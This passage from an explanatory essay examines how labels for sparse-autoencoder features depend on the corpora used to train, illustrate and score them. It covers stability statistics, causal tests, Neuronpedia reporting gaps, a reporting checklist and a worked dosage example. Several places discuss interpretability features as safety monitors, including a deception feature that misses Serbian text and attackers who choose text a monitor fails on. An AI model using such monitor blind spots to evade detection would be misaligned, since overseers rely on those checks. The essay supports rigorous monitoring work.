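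People also need to know the label's limits before they rely on it. A safety team that uses the "deception" feature to monitor Serbian text will miss the same messages whether the label is wrong or merely incomplete.

A third possibility is that the disagreement between corpora is mostly noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) tested how stable the scores of automated interpretation are. The study used SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored the labels with four common methods. One experiment changed the corpus, using samples of 10,000 short passages from the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. Another kept the corpus and drew new examples from it at random.

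They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps the same score and about 0 if a feature's scores are no more alike than scores from different features. The table shows results for two of the methods. In *simulation*, a language model uses the label to predict the activation on each token. In *detection*, the model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

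| Method and model | Agreement across corpora | Agreement across draws from one corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia-160M | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Simulation, Apertus-8B | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Detection, Pythia-160M | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Detection, Apertus-8B | 0.41 | 0.07 |

Scores agreed poorly across corpora, but in five of the eight comparisons (four methods on two models) they agreed even less across draws from a single corpus. The two kinds of agreement were measured with slightly different versions of the correlation, so small differences between them mean little. Still, if a feature's score changes this much when only the examples change, a different score on Wikipedia is weak evidence that the feature works differently there.

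van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that some features may be specific to one kind of text. They argue that this can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which they describe as two general web collections. That argument is weaker than the one from repeated draws, because the Pile also contains code, books and academic papers. The results also concern the scores more than the labels. Two automatic measures of similarity rated the labels from different conditions as much alike even when their scores differed widely.

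Some features had no score on some corpora. Of the Pythia features in the study, 258 fired at least once in the Pile sample but only 215 did in the Wikipedia sample. Requiring ten examples for every feature would have removed 51% of the Apertus features. A comparison limited to features that fire often enough on every corpus would leave out the features most likely to be specialised.

### Evidence that some meanings are stable

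Other features seem to keep their meaning on inputs very different from the examples that suggested it. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, yet one feature fires on both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also responded to relevant pictures.

The Golden Gate feature also activated on text in other languages. The group gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every example, the Golden Gate feature had a higher average activation than any other feature.

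This is probably because Sonnet, which processes both text and images, represents the bridge with much the same direction in both, so the SAE could find that direction from text alone. For such a concept, the choice between two text corpora may matter little, as long as both mention it often enough for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

Templeton and colleagues chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, and said that they don't represent the dictionary as a whole. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature, and the strong ones almost always matched the label. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature fired weakly on instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts. The rated activations came from the SAE's training text, so the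 pictures illustrate the features but don't measure their accuracy on images.

The group also found it much harder to measure *sensitivity*, meaning how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. Ratings of the texts on which a feature fires don't show which texts it misses, so they wouldn't reveal failures like those Karne found in Serbian. The Wikipedia sentences are a basic check of sensitivity, but they cover only one famous bridge with a distinctive name.

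The other cases also show signs of stability. In the BERT study, the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are" were the words whose frequency most often rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This suggests that the most stable directions in BERT may concern grammar or style more than subject matter. McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in some Pythia models, so the broader description of L10H7 seems to apply beyond one network.

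### What a causal test can and can't settle

A causal test measures a unit's effect on the output, not which inputs activate it, so Templeton and colleagues tested the two separately. Their "errors in code" feature activated on many kinds of bugs, and setting it to three times its maximum activation made Sonnet produce an error message for code that had no error.

A successful intervention doesn't show that the label describes when the feature fires. Researchers often steer a model on prompts where the feature is normally off, which tests the effect of the feature's direction but not when the feature normally activates. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial data in which some SAE features had nearly the right direction for a known concept but stayed off whenever the concept was present. Such a feature might work well for steering even though it couldn't be used to detect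 the concept.

An intervention that doesn't change the output is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate. In GPT-2 small, the attention head L10H7 normally weakens the prediction of a word before a later head, L11H10, acts on it. When researchers remove L10H7, the prediction stays strong, and L11H10 often suppresses it more than usual. Measuring only the final output would therefore understate what L10H7 does in the intact model.

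The results of causal tests also depend on the prompts. Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to a large negative value while Sonnet processed a program with a misspelt variable, and Sonnet predicted the result that the correct program would give. When they added one more Python prompt symbol at the end of the text, the same intervention made Sonnet rewrite the program without the mistake. They noted that this rewriting was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

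The causal test of refusal features in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* has a similar limit. The researchers removed the chat SAE's best refusal feature while the model responded to 100 harmful requests, and this reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction. The chat feature's direction therefore matters for refusing those requests, but the test didn't include coding questions or translations, so it doesn't show how the same change would affect them.

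## Choosing, reporting and controlling the corpus

Most people who use SAE features download a trained SAE from a public collection and look up its features on Neuronpedia, so other people have chosen the corpora used to train the SAE and label its features. Before relying on a label, users need to know which text it was based on.

### The text behind public SAEs and their labels

McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2's base-model SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. They don't name a public dataset, so users can't check how often a rare concept occurred in the training text. Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, used the public dataset SlimPajama.

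The examples behind a label may come from different text. The table combines the training details with what Neuronpedia lists on four feature pages.

| SAE | SAE training corpus | Example corpus | Amount searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, base Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | SlimPajama | 3.1 million tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2, base Gemma 3 27B | text like Gemma 3's pretraining data | a version of the Pile | 101 million tokens |
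| Gemma Scope 2, chat Gemma 3 27B | the same, then Gemma's replies to public chat prompts | "lmsys + oasst1" | 122 million tokens |
| Andy Arditi's SAE, chat Llama 3.1 8B | a version of the Pile | "Various" | not given |

On Neuronpedia, a user sees a feature's label first and has to scroll down to "Configuration" to find the corpus. For the base Gemma feature and another feature about uploading files, Neuronpedia names the example corpus but not the SAE training corpus. It labels a feature of the chat model "levels of impact, difficulty, value" and shows "No Scores" beside the label. Users also can't tell from the entry "lmsys + oasst1" whether the replies in the examples are Gemma's own. For a feature labelled "dashboard", Neuronpedia gives the entry "Various", from which users learn almost nothing about the corpus.

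These differences arise partly because whoever prepares the pages chooses the text. In *SAEDashboard*, a program that produces such pages, the user chooses the dataset and the number of passages to search.

The amount of text searched also matters. If a trigger occurs at random once in 5 million tokens, the Llama Scope sample has about a 53% chance of missing it, while the base Gemma sample would contain it about 20 times. Passage length matters too. The Llama Scope SAE has a context size of 1,024 tokens, but its examples come from 128-token passages. Paulo and colleagues found that shorter passages left more features without any examples.

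### What to report

van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist for studies that score feature labels. It covers the text used to evaluate features, but the earlier cases suggest several additions.

| Item | What to state | In the checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Example and scoring corpora | name, size and domain of each | yes |
| SAE training corpus | the same details | no |
| Languages | approximate share of each language in all three corpora | no |
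| Sampling | number of examples and how they were chosen | yes |
| Draws | number of independent samples | yes |
| Label writer | model and version | yes |
| Scorer | model and version | no |
| Formatting | passage length, chat template and control tokens | no |
| Stability | at least one measure of whether results repeat | yes |

A description such as "the Pile, 10 million tokens" doesn't make clear whether the tokens were used to train the SAE, supply the examples or test the labels. If one collection was used for all three, the report should say so. It should also say whether the passages used for scoring were separate from those shown to the label writer. For chat text, it should say whether the model under study wrote the replies and whether the examples included control tokens.

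The checklist's last item comes from the group's Stability Check. A researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, such as the corpus or the label writer. The group recommends starting with new random draws of examples, since varying these takes the fewest resources and often has the largest effect.

The check uses two measures. One is the intraclass correlation, which should be at least 0.5. The other tests whether the same features come out on top. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of the $k$ best-scoring features in two runs, then

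$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{J_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $J_{\text{chance}}$ is the overlap expected from random rankings. The lift should be at least 2.

This second threshold is easier to pass than it sounds. With 250 features and $k=10$, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 features on average. A lift of 2 corresponds to about 0.8 shared features, so two runs could pass with only one top-ten feature in common. A researcher who plans to select ten features for further study should report how many stayed in the top ten, as well as the lift.

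A correlation below 0.5 can also mislead, because the correlation depends on how much the features differ from one another. Suppose repeated scores for the same feature have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.8. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the correlation is 0.2, although the measurement error is the same.

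Scores that pass both thresholds repeat reasonably well, but the labels may still be wrong, since the check concerns what van der Ben and colleagues call reliability rather than validity. A label that names the wrong property could get the same score on every draw if that property always occurs with the right one in the corpus. Repeated draws also can't reveal a trigger that the corpus lacks. The group tested one layer in each of two models with a single scoring model, so other setups may need different thresholds.

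### Controls and their costs

Researchers can look for these remaining errors directly. The controls below catch different mistakes, and none of them replaces all the others.

| Control | What it can catch | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| A second corpus, ranked separately | a trigger missing from the first corpus | another search and another label |
| Examples from all activation levels | a label that fits only the strongest activations | the new label may be too vague |
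| Matched texts that differ in one property | a label based on the wrong property | the texts take time to write and check |
| Random directions and random texts | patterns that almost any set of examples would show | extra labels to write and score |
| Texts written to break the label | a label that is too broad or too narrow | the writer may not think of the right test |
| Precision and recall | the rates of false alarms and misses | someone must judge many texts |
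| Several descriptions per feature | a meaning hidden behind a more common one | more descriptions to test |
| Labels read from the feature's direction | a meaning that the examples don't show | the reader itself has to learn from existing labels |

A second corpus is most useful if it differs from the first in the same way that the intended use does. For a customer-service monitor, real support chats are better than another web collection. Labelling adds little cost. EleutherAI estimates less than a cent per GPT-2 feature, even at the higher price it gives for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That estimate covers only the calls to the model that writes the labels. The researcher also has to run the second corpus through the model being studied and the SAE.

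The label also depends on how examples are selected from each corpus. According to van der Ben and colleagues' survey of earlier work, showing the label writer texts that don't activate the feature tends to make the label less specific but helps it cover more of what the feature responds to. Labels based on more examples score slightly higher, though this may be because they are more general rather than more accurate.

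Matched texts require more work. For Karne's Serbian test, native speakers checked sentence pairs 1,200 times to validate the paraphrases of only 300 sentences. The test also needed the unrelated sentences, because without them a feature that fires on any Cyrillic sentence could be mistaken for one that responds to the content.

Random baselines show how good a label would look if the unit had no special meaning. For an SAE feature, the researcher can take a random direction, set a threshold so that it fires as often as the feature, and label it by the same procedure. The problem may extend to whole networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual scores don't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

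### Writing texts to break a label

In automated interpretation, a language model usually writes a label once. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, let the model run experiments and revise the label:

1. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten top-activating examples and proposes four explanations.
2. For each explanation, it writes a text that ought to activate the feature.
3. The system runs the text through the model and the SAE and records the activation.
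4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries a different text.

Neuronpedia's method had labelled a feature in Qwen3-4b as responding to English contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate when the system tested "won't" and "don't", so the label was changed to describe a detector for the ending of "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, activated on locks that coordinate parts of a program but not on "He turned the lock on the door." Its final label describes both the code that activates it and the everyday uses of "lock" that don't, so users can see where the label stops applying.

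Han and colleagues compared the two methods on ten randomly chosen features from each of 12 layers, four in each of three models. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods. Averaged over the layers, generative accuracy, which measures how well new text written from a label activates the feature, rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well the label predicts activations on other text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

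The larger gain is partly expected, because the system revises its labels using much the same test. Generative accuracy also favors narrow labels. If a feature fires on medicines and recipes, texts written from the label "medicines" can activate it every time, even though the label omits recipes. The method also starts from Neuronpedia's top examples, so GPT-5 may never propose a meaning that is missing from them.

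*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used activations to train the model that writes the labels. This model receives a feature's direction and proposes several labels. Another model writes texts that fit each label, and the label's score is the feature's highest activation on those texts. Training then favours the highest-scoring label over a plausible alternative that scored lower. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, generative accuracy was 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% for labels by the trained model. Much of the improvement over the default therefore came from using a stronger label writer.

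One feature shows what the default method can miss. Its Neuronpedia label mentioned coding syntax and web development, but a text about HTML written to fit that label didn't activate it. The trained writer named the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart reached an activation of 135.5, well above the feature's listed maximum of 80.6. If that maximum came from the stored examples, they didn't include the feature's strongest triggers. However, the highest activation has a weakness as a training signal, because one successful text is enough for a high score even if the others fail.

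### Misses, multiple meanings and labels without examples

Texts written from a label mainly test whether the labelled concept activates the feature. A full test also covers what else activates it. Huang and colleagues' standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* requires both high precision (activating texts fit the label) and high recall (texts that fit the label activate the unit).

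Precision is usually easier to measure than recall, because the researcher can take a random sample of the texts on which the feature fires and judge whether each one fits the label. Measuring recall requires finding texts that fit the label whether or not the feature fires. If a concept appears in 0.6% of passages, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about six examples, so the researcher needs another way to find more. A keyword search is quick but tends to find obvious examples, while a language model can search more broadly but also makes mistakes.

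If a feature fires on several unrelated things, a single label may be too narrow or very vague. PRISM, a 2025 method that Karne describes, allows several descriptions per feature. A researcher can then report precision for the whole set and recall for each description. Multiple descriptions are most useful when the examples come from several corpora, because the method can only separate meanings that appear in the examples.

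*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels a new feature without searching for examples. It inserts the feature's direction at an intermediate layer of a Gemma 3 model and trains the later layers to write a description. After training, the direction is the only information the model receives about the feature.

A corpus still influences the result, because the training labels came from Neuronpedia, which based them on top-activating examples. Meng and colleagues also judged their descriptions by whether they agreed with Neuronpedia's. In the best layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, the descriptions agreed for 52–56% of features sampled from the whole dictionary. In the last layer tested in the 1-billion-parameter model, they agreed for only 4–7%. The group acknowledges that agreement doesn't establish correctness. When the two descriptions differ, either could be wrong,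 but the new one may suggest a meaning worth testing.

### From a first label to a stated range

A hypothetical example shows how these controls work together. A researcher searches 100,000 web passages and finds that the 20 that activate a feature most strongly all give medicine doses, such as "take 20 mg twice a day". She labels the feature "medication doses".

She then searches 100,000 chat passages. The 20 strongest examples are again about medicine, so comparing top examples would seem to confirm the label. But when she sorts all the passages on which the feature fires, including those with weak activations, she finds a large difference:

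| Passages on which the feature fires | Web pages | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses | 410 | 72 |
| Recipe quantities | 60 | 640 |
| Other amounts to add or apply, such as fertiliser | 10 | 48 |
| Anything else | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 800 |

The label's precision is 82% on web pages but only 9% on chats. The feature fires on 410 of the 500 web passages that mention a dose and 72 of the 90 such chat passages, so recall is about 80% on both and doesn't reveal the problem. A test using only medical text would have supported the label on either corpus.

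She changes the label to "amounts to take, add or apply", and precision rises to 96% on web pages and 95% on chats. To measure recall, she has a language model look for every passage with such an amount and checks a sample by hand. The model finds 600 passages on web pages and 1,000 in chats. The feature fires on 480 of the web passages (80% recall) and 760 of the chat passages (76%). As a baseline, she labels 20 random directions, with thresholds that make them fire as often as the feature. Their labels have a typical precision of 40%, so the feature's label is clearly better than chance.

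The new label could still be based on the wrong property, so she writes 100 sentences and changes one thing at a time:

| Version | Example | Sentences that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction with a number and unit | "Add 20 ml of vinegar." | 84 |
| Description with the same amount | "The bottle holds 20 ml of vinegar." | 6 |
| Instruction without a number | "Add some vinegar." | 9 |
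| The original instruction in Spanish | "Añade 20 ml de vinagre." | 31 |

Her final label is "numerical amounts with units in English instructions to take, add or apply something". With it, she reports the precision and recall for web pages and chats, notes that the feature missed 69 of the 100 Spanish instructions, and says that she hasn't tested code or tool output. She also reports how she chose the corpora and sampled the passages. Someone else can then decide whether the label is good enough for an English recipe assistant, and would know that it needs more testing before being used for Spanish medical advice.

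### When one narrow corpus is enough

A single specialised corpus can be the right choice when the label will only be used on similar text. A hospital looking for dosage errors in its own discharge letters has little need to know what a feature does on sports reports. It should still keep some letters for testing and repeat the test if the letters change, such as when staff adopt a new template.

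Narrow text can also be best for training the SAE. The claim about chat text and Llama that Kissane and colleagues cited seems to come from Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Goodfire says it tried various combinations of datasets. The company was describing its own product, but its account fits the later evidence from other chat models.

The corpus used to score a monitor also needs a realistic proportion of the cases the monitor is meant to catch. Suppose a feature fires on 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If half the test requests are harmful, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 9% are correct. The hospital should therefore test on letters as they normally arrive, though it may need to add known errors to measure recall.

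A narrow corpus is harder to justify when the goal is to discover what a feature means. The researcher would need to know in advance which kinds of text matter, and several of the misleading labels in earlier cases came from corpora that had seemed reasonable.

### The objection that deployment can't be covered

Someone could object that these practices only postpone the problem, because however many corpora a researcher tests, the next one could require a different label. People will use a deployed model in languages and formats that no researcher included, and an attacker can choose text on which a monitor fails.

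This is true of any description based on examples, however large the sample. If a feature makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen chats, the researcher can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such chats is below 0.1%. That result doesn't bound the error rate on tool output, or on chats written by someone trying to avoid detection.

The objection is strongest against labels that are meant to hold everywhere. A label with a stated range is a smaller claim, and new data can contradict it. A monitoring team can also use the range to decide when to be careful. If a tenth of incoming messages are in an untested language, the team can test a sample of them or use another method for that traffic. A rise in the SAE's reconstruction error may be a useful warning of unfamiliar text. But a low error isn't enough to show that a label still works, since the BERT neuron's apparent meaning changed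 between two kinds of text that the model had been trained on.

One of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs has about 262,000 features, too many for anyone to write matched sentences for all of them. Naming the corpora and labelling every feature on a second one is still feasible at that scale. Slower tests such as matched sentences make more sense for the few features that a team uses to block requests, change a model's behaviour or support a claim about safety. The team can keep sampling new text for those features after deployment, including text on which they stay off, and revise the stated range when the results change.
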